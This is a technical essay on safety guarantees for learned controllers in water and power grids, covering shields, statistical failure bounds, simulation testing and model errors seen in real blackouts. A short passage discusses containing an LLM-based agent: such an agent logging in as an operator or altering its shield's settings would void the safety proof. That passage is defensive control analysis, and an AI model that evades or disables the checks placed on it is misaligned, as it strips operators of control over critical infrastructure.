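The work a shield does depends on the plant and the backup, not on the size of the learned controller. Goodall makes this explicit with a proof that holds for any neural network. The method also works when the plant's equations are unknown. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The shield then passes a command only if the backup would very probably return the plant to a known invariant set within a fixed number of steps.

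The method still requires prior knowledge, because it assumes that someone has already supplied a backup controller and a correct invariant set for that controller. Developing both would be most of the work for a regional grid.

The same reasoning extends to agents built on large language models, which have far too many parameters for current verifiers. This is an inference from the proof, since none of the shielding studies above tested such an agent. The agent must propose commands in a form that the shield can check, such as a numerical setpoint. It might take many seconds to answer, so it would suit the setpoint layer better than fast regulation. The backup would have to run the plant whenever no command arrived in time.

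The shield would also have to control every route from the agent to the equipment. If the agent could log in to the control software as an operator, or change the shield's settings, the proof would no longer apply. Sha and colleagues planned for untrusted software of this kind in 1995. They claim that their version with three computers that monitor one another can tolerate malicious actions confined to one machine, even by someone with full administrator rights on it. The learned agent and the shield should therefore run on separate machines, and the agent should have no way to change the shield.

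### The cost in performance

A weak backup controller can recover from fewer states, so the shield has to intervene earlier and more often. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce these interventions by training the switching rule with reinforcement learning. In most of their simulated vehicle scenarios, the untrusted controller spent significantly more time in control than it did under existing methods.

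The shield's risk threshold also affects performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield. A 5% risk would be far too high for a drinking-water supply, so a utility will usually have to use a stricter shield and accept lower performance.

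Shielding a controller can also use less fuel than training it with penalties for power shortages. When Nekoei and colleagues compared the two approaches, the penalised controllers became overcautious and burned more fuel, and some still caused shortages. Penalising the shielded controller each time the shield intervened also made it overcautious, so the best result came from training with the shield and no penalty.

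A shield can enforce safety constraints, but it cannot make a bad controller perform well. When Nekoei and colleagues sent random commands through their shield, the microgrid still met its constraints but performed poorly. In Malik's outage tests, the shield rejected about 15% of the non-hierarchical policy's actions. When a shield rejects actions that often, operators should find out why before they trust the reported savings.

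## Statistical guarantees from testing and simulation

Some plants have no known set of recoverable states for a shield to use, and many neural networks are too large for a verifier. An operator can still count how often the controller fails and use statistics to bound its failure rate. The bound depends on how the operator collected the data, and it doesn't guarantee that the controller will handle any particular storm or fault.

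### What failure-free operation shows

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. At a rate of $3/n$ this chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. An engineer who observes $n$ hours without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that

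$$\lambda \le \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 95% confidence level means that a controller with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the controller's failure rate is below $3/n$ need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test. If the controller fails once during the test, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

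If Chubu's voltage system in Nagano had no dangerous failure from its start in May 2023 to early October 2026, it would have run for almost 30,000 hours without one. That is enough to show a rate below about one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, which still allows nearly one a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The confidence in that figure is only 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without a failure.

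### The failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate continuously, each level sets an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
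|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Even the SIL 1 limit is not very strict for a large operator. If the controller at each of K-water's 43 treatment works failed dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the company could expect almost four dangerous failures a year.

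Many copies of a controller can accumulate hours faster than one. 43 identical controllers would reach the SIL 1 figure in less than ten months, though SIL 4 would still take about 800 years. Adding up their hours is valid only if they run the same software and fail independently. If K-water fits a separate model at each works, it has 43 different controllers, and their hours can't be added together. A storm that crosses the whole country also exposes many works to similar conditions at once, so it is closer to one trial than to 43.

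These levels apply to safety functions, such as those performed by a relay or a float switch. A learned controller that only adjusts setpoints may not need to meet one if the protection beneath it works. If a utility replaced that protection with a learned program, the program would have to meet the level.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

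### The case against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was one of two 1993 papers that made this problem widely known. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

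Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing and debugging continue. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

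Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Three clean years therefore give only even odds of three more.

Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli show that the expected test time is proportional to the number of decisions the system makes per hour. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a controller that makes ten decisions a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that makes a decision every hour needs 32 years, and a daily one needs 16 months. Butler and Finelli give little weight to this exception because real-time systems such as flight controls are rarely that slow, but water systems often are. The reservoir's pump changes once an hour, and K-water's software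 acts every one to five minutes.

However, the calculation treats each decision as an independent trial, even though a reservoir's level depends on many earlier decisions. A fair test would have to simulate whole days or weeks, which takes longer. It would also need a reliable way to judge whether the controller acted correctly.

### Combining tests with other evidence

The main reply to these arguments is that engineers usually have more evidence than a test record. They know how the system is built, and they may have a proof or experience with similar designs.

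Suppose a learned controller fills a reservoir and an independent float switch stops the pump before the tank overflows. The controller runs for 3,000 hours without triggering the switch, which shows with 95% confidence that it would trigger the switch less than once in 1,000 hours. A technician also lifts the float 3,000 times and the pump stops every time, so the switch fails less than once in 1,000 demands with the same confidence. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one overflow in a million hours, with at least 90% confidence overall. The controller's test takes about four months, whereas testing the complete system for the same overflow rate at 95% confidence would take about 340 years.

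The multiplication is valid only if the switch is no more likely to fail when it is needed than at other times. A hard frost, for example, could jam both the float and the level sensor. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because inputs that are difficult for one program are often difficult for another.

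A proof or design review can supply prior evidence. Suppose it gives the engineer 90% confidence that the controller has no dangerous fault at all. In the other 10% of cases the failure rate could be anything. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty controller survives $n$ hours. After $n$ clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next $n$ is at most

$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{0.1\,x(1-x)}{0.9 + 0.1\,x} \approx 2.6\%.$$

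The test would probably have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that causes very rare ones probably won't matter soon. The observer with no prior belief would put the chance of a failure at 50%. Over the next $10n$ hours, the engineer's figure rises to about 7% and the observer's to 91%.

The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if $n$ applications of a development method have all succeeded, the next will succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes would give 92%, but the engineer would need to know that all ten controllers were reliable enough and that the new one is similar. A proof might justify more confidence, but only about the plant's mathematical description.

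Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining evidence helps, but not enough for the strictest targets. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. They put more emphasis than before on how much confidence a claim deserves, given doubts about its evidence and assumptions. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false, and that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what reliability its recommended practices support.

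Their position seems right for learned controllers too. An engineer can justify a much stronger claim about a small controller with a proof and a separate protective device than about a large one with only a test record, but still has to defend the prior belief and the independence assumption.

### Bounds from sampled scenarios

Engineers can run many simulated scenarios and measure the proportion that fail. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. It therefore takes 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 1%. If some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the corresponding upper bound on $p$.

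GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this method in *CORE-RL* to test learned controllers whose vendors won't reveal how they work. They draw a new starting state and new noise for every run, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. They also count a run as a failure if the controller doesn't complete its task, because otherwise a controller could avoid safety violations by ending every run early.

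Such tests can need many runs, as *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) notes. The paper uses one to check whether a learned controller keeps a simulated chemical reactor within its limits. Higher confidence requires fewer extra runs than a lower failure rate. Showing that a failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence and about 138,000 at 99.9999%. Showing that it is at most a tenth of that would take ten times as many runs at any confidence level.

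These bounds require test scenarios that were not used to design the controller. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and generates separate scenarios for design and validation. If a designer keeps adjusting a controller until it passes the same 299 runs, the result no longer supports the 1% bound.

The scenario approach can reuse the design scenarios, because it accounts for how much freedom the designer had. An optimisation program chooses $d$ variables so that the solution satisfies the constraints in all $M$ sampled scenarios. For convex problems, the probability $V$ that the solution violates a constraint in a new scenario obeys

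$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{M}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{M-i}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated chance of a violation in a new scenario. The right-hand side bounds the chance that an unlucky sample produced a solution whose violation probability exceeds $\varepsilon$. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the required number of scenarios grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, but only logarithmically as the permitted chance of an unlucky sample shrinks. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so engineers usually have to validate the trained network on fresh scenarios.

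*Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) applies the formula to a controller for a home battery with solar panels. The controller is an optimisation program, not a neural network. For its day-ahead plan, the study uses 14,000 scenarios to support a violation probability of at most 1%, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that an unrepresentative sample made this limit wrong.

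The sample is probably too small for that claim. The study describes a problem with a few hundred variables, but the formula gives its figure of 13,975 scenarios for only 93 variables. With 200, it would require more than 26,000. When the controller has to update its plan every 15 minutes, the study uses only 100 scenarios for each decision, and the formula gives no guarantee from so few if the problem has more than 100 variables. An occasional mistake with a home battery does little harm, but a utility should check this arithmetic before relying on a similar claim.

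Bounding the probability of failure indirectly can also waste data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) tested a storage controller on a simulated 14-node grid, where the goal was to limit the probability of severe line overloads. With 1,500 samples, the paper's method, which limits this probability directly, found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials. A baseline that instead limited the average overload found no acceptable policy, even with 10,000 samples.

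### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error for almost any prediction without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose a water company has recorded its forecast errors for 99 past days and takes the 95th smallest as its margin. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list, the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 5%.

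The ranks are equally likely if the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Days drawn independently from a fixed distribution satisfy this condition. A heatwave breaks it, because tomorrow will resemble today more than it resembles a day last winter.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 days the company might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025) shows that the coverage for one fixed set follows a Beta distribution. In this example, about one set in twenty would give a margin that fails on at least 9% of days. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) therefore uses a version that bounds the failure probability for the set the engineer actually has, at a stated confidence level.

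*End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how much spare generation a grid should hold, aiming to cover the forecast error in at least 95% of future hours. That could leave more than 400 hours a year uncovered, and the paper notes that the 95% target doesn't account for equipment failures, limits on how quickly generators can change output, or errors in the model.

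The same method can help decide whether to install a controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) labels 500 controllers as safe or unsafe in simulation and uses them to calibrate a rule for deploying a new controller, rejecting it or leaving the decision open. If the decision is left open, a conventional controller runs the plant. In tests on simulated papermaking and a chemical process, 4.4% of the deployed controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

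The theorem behind the rule guarantees at most a 10% chance that a controller is both unsafe and deployed. This limit is a share of all controllers, not just the deployed ones, so a rule that deployed 20 out of 100 controllers would meet it even if 10 of those 20 were unsafe. The new controller must also be exchangeable with the 500 used for calibration. A vendor that trains 20 controllers and submits the one with the best results violates this condition.

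### Rare-event sampling

When failures are rare, most runs of an ordinary simulation reveal little about them. Jang and colleagues instead search for the conditions where a controller starts to fail. Their search took 152 runs per controller, while comparable searches needed 280 to 320. The proportion of failures in such a search doesn't estimate the failure rate in normal operation, because the runs are concentrated near the conditions that cause failure. They therefore calibrate their rule on separate scenarios drawn from the expected operating conditions.

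Importance sampling can use a biased sample if the engineer corrects for the bias. Suppose a reservoir fails only when hourly demand is in its top tenth for six hours in a row, and demand is independent from hour to hour. The probability of this is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, so an engineer would need 100 million ordinary runs to see about 100 failures.

The engineer can instead make high demand occur half the time. One run in 64 then fails, so 6,400 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure gets a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064$ to correct for how much more often it occurs in the biased simulation. Multiplying this weight by the failure rate of 1/64 gives the correct failure probability of one in a million.

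The runs have to be independent, and the engineer needs the right probabilities to calculate the weights. If high demand really occurs in 20% of hours, the true failure probability is 64 times higher. The method can also miss a kind of failure that the biased simulation rarely visits, and the calculated margin of error may not reflect this.

Splitting is an alternative that doesn't change the probabilities. When a simulated reservoir falls to 3 metres, for instance, the software saves the simulation's state and starts several new runs from there, then does the same at 2 metres. If a tenth of the original runs reach 3 metres, a tenth of the next group reach 2 metres, and the reservoir runs dry in a tenth of the last group, the estimated probability is one in a thousand. Runs that share a starting state are not independent, so engineers repeat the whole procedure with fresh runs to calculate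 the margin of error. For both methods, the confidence level applies to the estimate of the simulated failure probability.

### Simulated hours

A simulator that covers a day of plant operation in one second can cover 34 years in three and a half hours. The 34,000 years for SIL 4 would take less than five months on a single computer. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the remaining doubt is then about the test software and the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

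The resulting bound applies to the simulated system, and whether it carries over to the plant depends on how well the simulator matches the plant. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, for example, gives the failure probability under a model fitted to the available data. If a reservoir simulator omits burst mains, running more simulations won't show how the controller responds to one.

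Testing a controller in a simulator is less reliable if the controller was also trained there. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) warns that training tends to find situations where the simulator's errors make the controller look better, and adds penalties for physically inconsistent behaviour to discourage this. A test in the same simulator would contain the same errors, so the controller could pass by exploiting them.

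Testing a controller on new scenarios doesn't show how it will perform under unfamiliar conditions if those scenarios come from the same distribution as the training data. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) tests learned controllers for a simulated nuclear reactor on new 48-hour scenarios, but acknowledges that these follow the training distribution.

### When the count starts again

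A failure-free record is evidence for only one version of a controller in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable it could make the system. Operators therefore need a long failure-free run after the repair to regain confidence. Retraining can change a controller's response to every input, so engineers have even less reason to count the previous version's operating hours. If a utility retrained its controller every month, each version would accumulate about 730 hours. A month without failures rules out only failure rates above about one every ten days.

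A new solar farm or transmission line also changes the conditions that the record describes. The controller itself can change them by operating the grid differently from the people it replaced. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) measures how misleading old data can become. Grid operators check whether the network could survive the loss of any single line. Fully calculating every possible outage is slow, so they use an approximate method to skip those that look harmless.

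Manoharan used past data to set a threshold at which no more than 15% of the skipped outages should cause an overload. When the three simulated grids were under greater stress, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages caused an overload on two of them. The past data came from easier conditions, in which the approximation was more accurate.

Manoharan's method collects new evidence at every operating point. It calculates the full effects of a random sample of possible outages, then uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to determine which of the others it can skip. For a single threshold, 19 sampled outages without an overload would support the 15% limit with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on past data or on the accuracy of the approximation. In Manoharan's tests, the method stayed within the limit on all three grids and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations.

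The 15% limit still lets some dangerous outages through, and the method covers overloaded lines but not voltage problems. Manoharan tested it with an optimisation-based controller and left a trained controller to future work. The approach works because the software can immediately calculate the effect of each sampled outage, but operators have no comparable way to sample the storms and equipment failures of coming decades.

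## The assumption that the model matches the real system

Results from neural network verifiers, shields and simulated tests apply to a model of the plant. If the model is wrong, even a flawless proof may not hold for the real plant. Engineers have several remedies, but each adds its own assumption, and past blackouts show how easily such assumptions fail.

### Ways a model can be wrong

The reservoir examples have already shown the effects of a worn pump, a faulty sensor and an hourly model that misses a dip. Different errors break different parts of the guarantee:

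| Error | Example | What fails in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The tank is narrower than the drawings show | $f$ has the right form but gives the wrong next state |
| Missing dynamics | Water arrives an hour after the pump command | The state $x$ lacks a variable that affects what happens next |
| Time step too long | The level dips and recovers within the hour | $x_k \in S$ holds at each step but not in between |
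| Unmeasured state | Nobody meters the output of rooftop solar panels | The controller cannot compute $\pi(x_k)$, and nobody can check that $x_0$ is in $X_0$ |
| Equipment change | The pump wears out | $f$ described the plant only until the change |
| Other controllers that react | A second reservoir draws on the same water main | The other controller's response takes the disturbance outside $W$ or changes $f$ |
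| Falsified readings | An attacker alters the level signal | The controller responds to a false state instead of $x_k$ |

Leaving dynamics out of a model can be worse than getting a number in it wrong. Suppose water takes an hour to travel from the pump to the reservoir, and the model omits this delay. The level is 2.5 metres, the pump has been off for the past hour, and the permitted range still lets the controller leave it off. After an hour of peak demand, the level is 1 metre. The controller now orders at least 1.5 metres, but that water won't arrive for another hour, and the town empties the reservoir in 40 minutes.

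The model has no variable for water in the pipe, so a better estimate of the pump's capacity would not have prevented this. An engineer who knows about the delay can easily repair the proof by adding that variable. Let $z$ be the level plus the water already on its way. If $z$ starts between 2.5 and 9.5 and the controller keeps $u$ within the pump's limits and between $4 - z$ and $10 - z$, then $z$ stays in that range. The next level is $z - d$, so it stays between 1 and 9 despite the delay.

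An unmeasured state makes two different situations look the same. Suppose a substation meter shows a district drawing 30 MW. The district may be using 30 MW, or it may be using 50 MW while rooftop solar panels supply 20 MW. If the panels disconnect, the draw stays at 30 MW in the first case and jumps to 50 MW in the second. A controller that reads only the meter can't distinguish the two cases, so a sound proof has to cover both.

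A worst-case guarantee holds even if a second controller determines the disturbances in response to the first, provided they stay in $W$, because the proof already allows an adversary to choose them. A probability bound that treats the disturbances as independent may not hold in that case.

Even worst-case proofs can conflict when they rely on the same resource. Suppose two identical reservoirs, each with its own proven controller, share a main that can raise their water levels by a combined 2.4 metres an hour. Demand averages 1 metre an hour at each, so the main is usually sufficient. In a heatwave, demand rises to 1.5 metres an hour at each, and the levels fall until both controllers must order at least that much. The main gives each reservoir only 1.2, so both levels keep falling by 0.3 metres an hour. Each proof is correct by itself, but together they assume a supply of at least 3 metres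 an hour.

In RAND's grid simulations, performance declined as more operators used AI. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, including moves that the others didn't expect. An engineer who had fitted $W$ to records of the old behaviour could have left those moves out. RAND's summary doesn't give the size of the decline or the share of AI-equipped operators at which it began, and a simulated result is a reason to investigate rather than a forecast. RAND recommends requiring power companies to report any use of AI in the grid, which would help engineers find out when their neighbours' behaviour had changed.

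Falsified readings differ from ordinary sensor faults because an attacker can choose them to look plausible. Suppose the town draws 1 metre an hour and the controller holds the level at 5 metres. An attacker alters the level signal to match a demand of 1.3 metres an hour. The readings look normal because that demand is within the model's range, and the controller pumps 0.3 metres an hour too much. The real level passes 9 metres in the fourteenth hour while the display still shows 5. A fixed margin for sensor error only delays the failure, because the error keeps growing. An independent float switch would stop the pump if the attacker couldn't disable that too.

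### Two grid events that the models missed

Power engineers have used detailed models for decades, and large disturbances have repeatedly shown gaps in them. A proof about a learned grid controller would have to rely on similar models, so these gaps are relevant to it, although the disturbances are not evidence against learned controllers in particular.

On 10 August 1996, a series of line and generator outages in the north-western United States started an oscillation in the power flowing toward California. It grew until the western grid split into four parts and about 7.5 million customers lost power. When engineers simulated the same outages with the standard planning models, the oscillation died away. They reproduced the collapse only after changing the models of several components, including generator controls, a long direct-current link and customers' equipment. A proof of stability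 based on the planning models could have been mathematically correct, and the grid would still have collapsed. Utilities in the region then began testing generators against their models, and validating the models later became a legal requirement.

The other event concerned inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation. The plants were still connected to the grid, but many inverters misread a brief distortion in the voltage as a drop in frequency and shut down, while others paused because the voltage was low. The planning models did not represent this behaviour properly.

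The shutdowns depended on the manufacturers' programming, which set how the inverters measured frequency and when they disconnected, so a more accurate physical model would not have predicted them. Modelers can get such details right only by obtaining the settings or testing the equipment, and a software update can change them afterwards.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. An official panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026.

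The blackout began with high voltage. Many generators in Spain were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. When some of them reduced their output or disconnected, the grid lost part of that absorption, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Spain and Portugal then lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and their remaining system collapsed.

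A simple calculation shows why such a cascade is hard to model. Suppose that each kilovolt of voltage rise disconnects enough generation to raise the voltage by another $r$ kilovolts. An initial rise of 1 kV then leads to a total rise of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r < 1.$$

The total rise is 5 kV if $r$ is 0.8 and 10 kV if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the voltage keeps rising until no plants are left to disconnect. An engineer who estimates $r$ as 0.9 when it is really 1 is off by only 10%, but will conclude that the voltage settles when it actually keeps rising. The real cascade was more complicated, because $r$ changes as plants disconnect, but small errors can matter just as much.

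Several of the panel's findings match kinds of model error in the table. Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage protection with thresholds below the limits in the rules, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. In a model where every plant followed the rules, these plants would have kept running. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, describes many protection settings as diverging from the requirements or not matching the system's needs.

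The output of small solar installations was an unmeasured state in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Shortly before the collapse, net load on the distribution grids rose by about 317 MW. Power Magazine attributes this partly to rooftop systems disconnecting because of high voltage, and data from two inverter manufacturers support that explanation.

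Spain uses shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, to lower the voltage. Operators had disconnected some of them during earlier oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E explains that operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. A model that treated all the reactors as immediately available would have overstated the grid's ability to recover.

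The emergency defences faced a disturbance outside the set their designers had planned for. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency drops, worked as intended in both countries, but its designers had mainly prepared for shortages of generation, not a rapid cascade caused by high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that load shedding can sometimes make excessive voltage worse. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, wrote the review under contract to the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa. It used the panel's earlier factual report and data from the sponsors, whose interests may have influenced the review.

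Spain's voltage limits were another weakness. The rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Suppose a controller had been proven to keep the voltage at or below 435 kV, assuming that generators stay connected. It could still have operated the grid right up to the point where that assumption could fail. Portugal's upper limit of 420 kV leaves more room for model error.

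The ENTSO-E slides do not list faulty models among the root causes, and the inquiry itself relied on simulations. These showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. They also showed that more inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in speed, would not have kept the two countries synchronised with Europe. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, reproduced the blackout on a standard test network. Engineers can evidently model the mechanism now that they know it, but anticipating it in a proof written beforehand would have been much harder.

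Even after eleven months, the panel lacked some of the data it needed for a complete reconstruction. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes passages that explain why. Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why their units had disconnected. Clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough for the panel to establish the exact order of events. Some plants were in parts of the grid that the transmission operators could not fully observe, so the panel had to estimate the resulting imbalance, and its list of disconnections may be incomplete.

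The panel's recommendations would improve future models. They include sharing dynamic models across Europe, saving a common snapshot of the grid model after a major event, checking protection settings, and studying small generators that operators cannot observe. Power Magazine notes that the recommendations are voluntary.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to put a limit on the model's error. Suppose the real reservoir level may differ from the predicted one by up to $\delta$ metres after each hour. The permitted range becomes

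$$\max(0,\ 2.5 + \delta - x)\ \le\ u\ \le\ \min(2,\ 9.5 - \delta - x).$$

At a level of 1, the pump must add at least $1.5 + \delta$, which is possible only if $\delta$ is at most 0.5. The upper limit at a level of 9 gives the same condition. The proof therefore holds for errors of up to half a metre an hour, whatever their source. It also assumes that the error never exceeds $\delta$, even under conditions that nobody has measured.

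Errors also accumulate when a controller or a shield predicts several steps ahead. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\delta$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the bound after 24 steps is 0.24. With $L = 1.1$, it is about 0.88. An invariant set avoids this growth because the proof starts again from a measured state at each step. But a shield that needs a long prediction, such as the nine-minute simulation for the village microgrid, should allow for the accumulated error.

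Sound over-approximation is a more flexible version of the same idea. The engineer replaces the single predicted state with a set $F(x,u)$ that must contain every state the plant could reach. For the district with rooftop solar, the model could allow any number of panels to disconnect at any moment. If the panels can supply at most 20 MW, the draw could rise from 30 MW to as much as 50 MW. The engineer doesn't need to know which panels will disconnect or why.

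This costs money, because the operator has to keep 20 MW of spare supply ready even though the panels usually stay connected. The 20 MW limit also has to be correct, and it becomes wrong if residents install more panels without telling the utility. A cautious range for one quantity doesn't cover a different failure, such as the loss of a transformer that the engineer assumed would never disconnect.

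Engineers can also learn the model from data and calculate how uncertain it is, but the calculation has to assume something about how the plant behaves between and beyond the measurements. Suppose a voltage model has been checked against readings at solar outputs of up to 420 MW, and its errors were no more than 0.2 kV. If engineers assume that the error changes by at most 0.05 kV for each extra megawatt, it could reach 0.7 kV at 430 MW and 4.2 kV at 500 MW. The error bound widens away from the data, as it should, and a controller can operate more cautiously there.

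The assumption of gradual change is often reasonable for pipes and power lines. It fails when a relay disconnects a plant at a threshold, because the behaviour changes abruptly and measurements just below the threshold may not reveal the coming change. A Gaussian process, the statistical model in Goodall's shield, relies on similar assumptions about how smoothly the plant behaves, and on others about measurement noise. If these assumptions are correct, the engineer can claim that the learned bounds hold with a confidence of, say, 99%. Without separate evidence for the model, the engineer can have no more confidence than that in a proof that relies on the bounds.

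A monitor compares the model's predictions with what the plant does. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends falling back to a more conservative policy when they differ. This adds the assumptions that the difference becomes visible while the plant can still recover, and that the backup works under conditions the original model did not predict.

The worn pump shows how a monitor can detect a fault too late. Suppose the level is 1 metre and the controller orders 1.5 metres, but the pump can add only 1.2. With demand between 0.5 and 1.5, the monitor's expected range for the next level is 1 to 2 metres. If demand is 1.1, the level ends at 1.1, which is within that range, so the monitor detects nothing. If demand is 1.3, the level ends at 0.9, and the monitor detects the problem only after the level has broken the limit. A flow meter and a weekly test at full power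 would reveal the wear much sooner.

Timing is a greater problem for a grid. In Spain, voltages started to rise at 12:32:00, and the system lost synchronism at 12:33:19. Automated analysis tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace them. A faster monitor might have detected the voltage rise within seconds, but it would have helped only if it could also act, for example by connecting the idle reactors automatically. The panel's simulations of larger reactive reserves suggest that such a response might have worked.

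A monitor also works only if its readings are genuine. In the reservoir attack, the false level readings always agree with the model, so comparing the two does not reveal the attack. Comparing the level readings with those from a separate flow meter would reveal it, unless the attacker had altered both signals consistently.

### From simulated risk to real risk

Some guarantees give a probability of failure in a simulator. To transfer that probability to the real plant, the engineer needs to know how much the two differ. Let $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$ be the probability distributions over everything that could happen during a run, with the same controller in both. Their total variation distance $D$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Failure is one such event, so

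$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure}) + D.$$

Suppose the simulated probability of failure is 0.000001 per day and the distance between the model and the real system is 0.01. The bound on the real probability is then 0.010001, or about 1% per day. At the simulated rate, the controller would fail about once in 2,700 years, but the bound allows more than three failures a year. Improving the controller to make its simulated risk a thousand times lower would barely reduce the bound, because almost all of it comes from the distance.

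The true risk may be far below 1%, because the distance between the simulator and the real plant includes differences that don't affect safety, and the plant may even be safer than the simulator. But an engineer who wants to claim a lower risk has to show why the differences are harmless.

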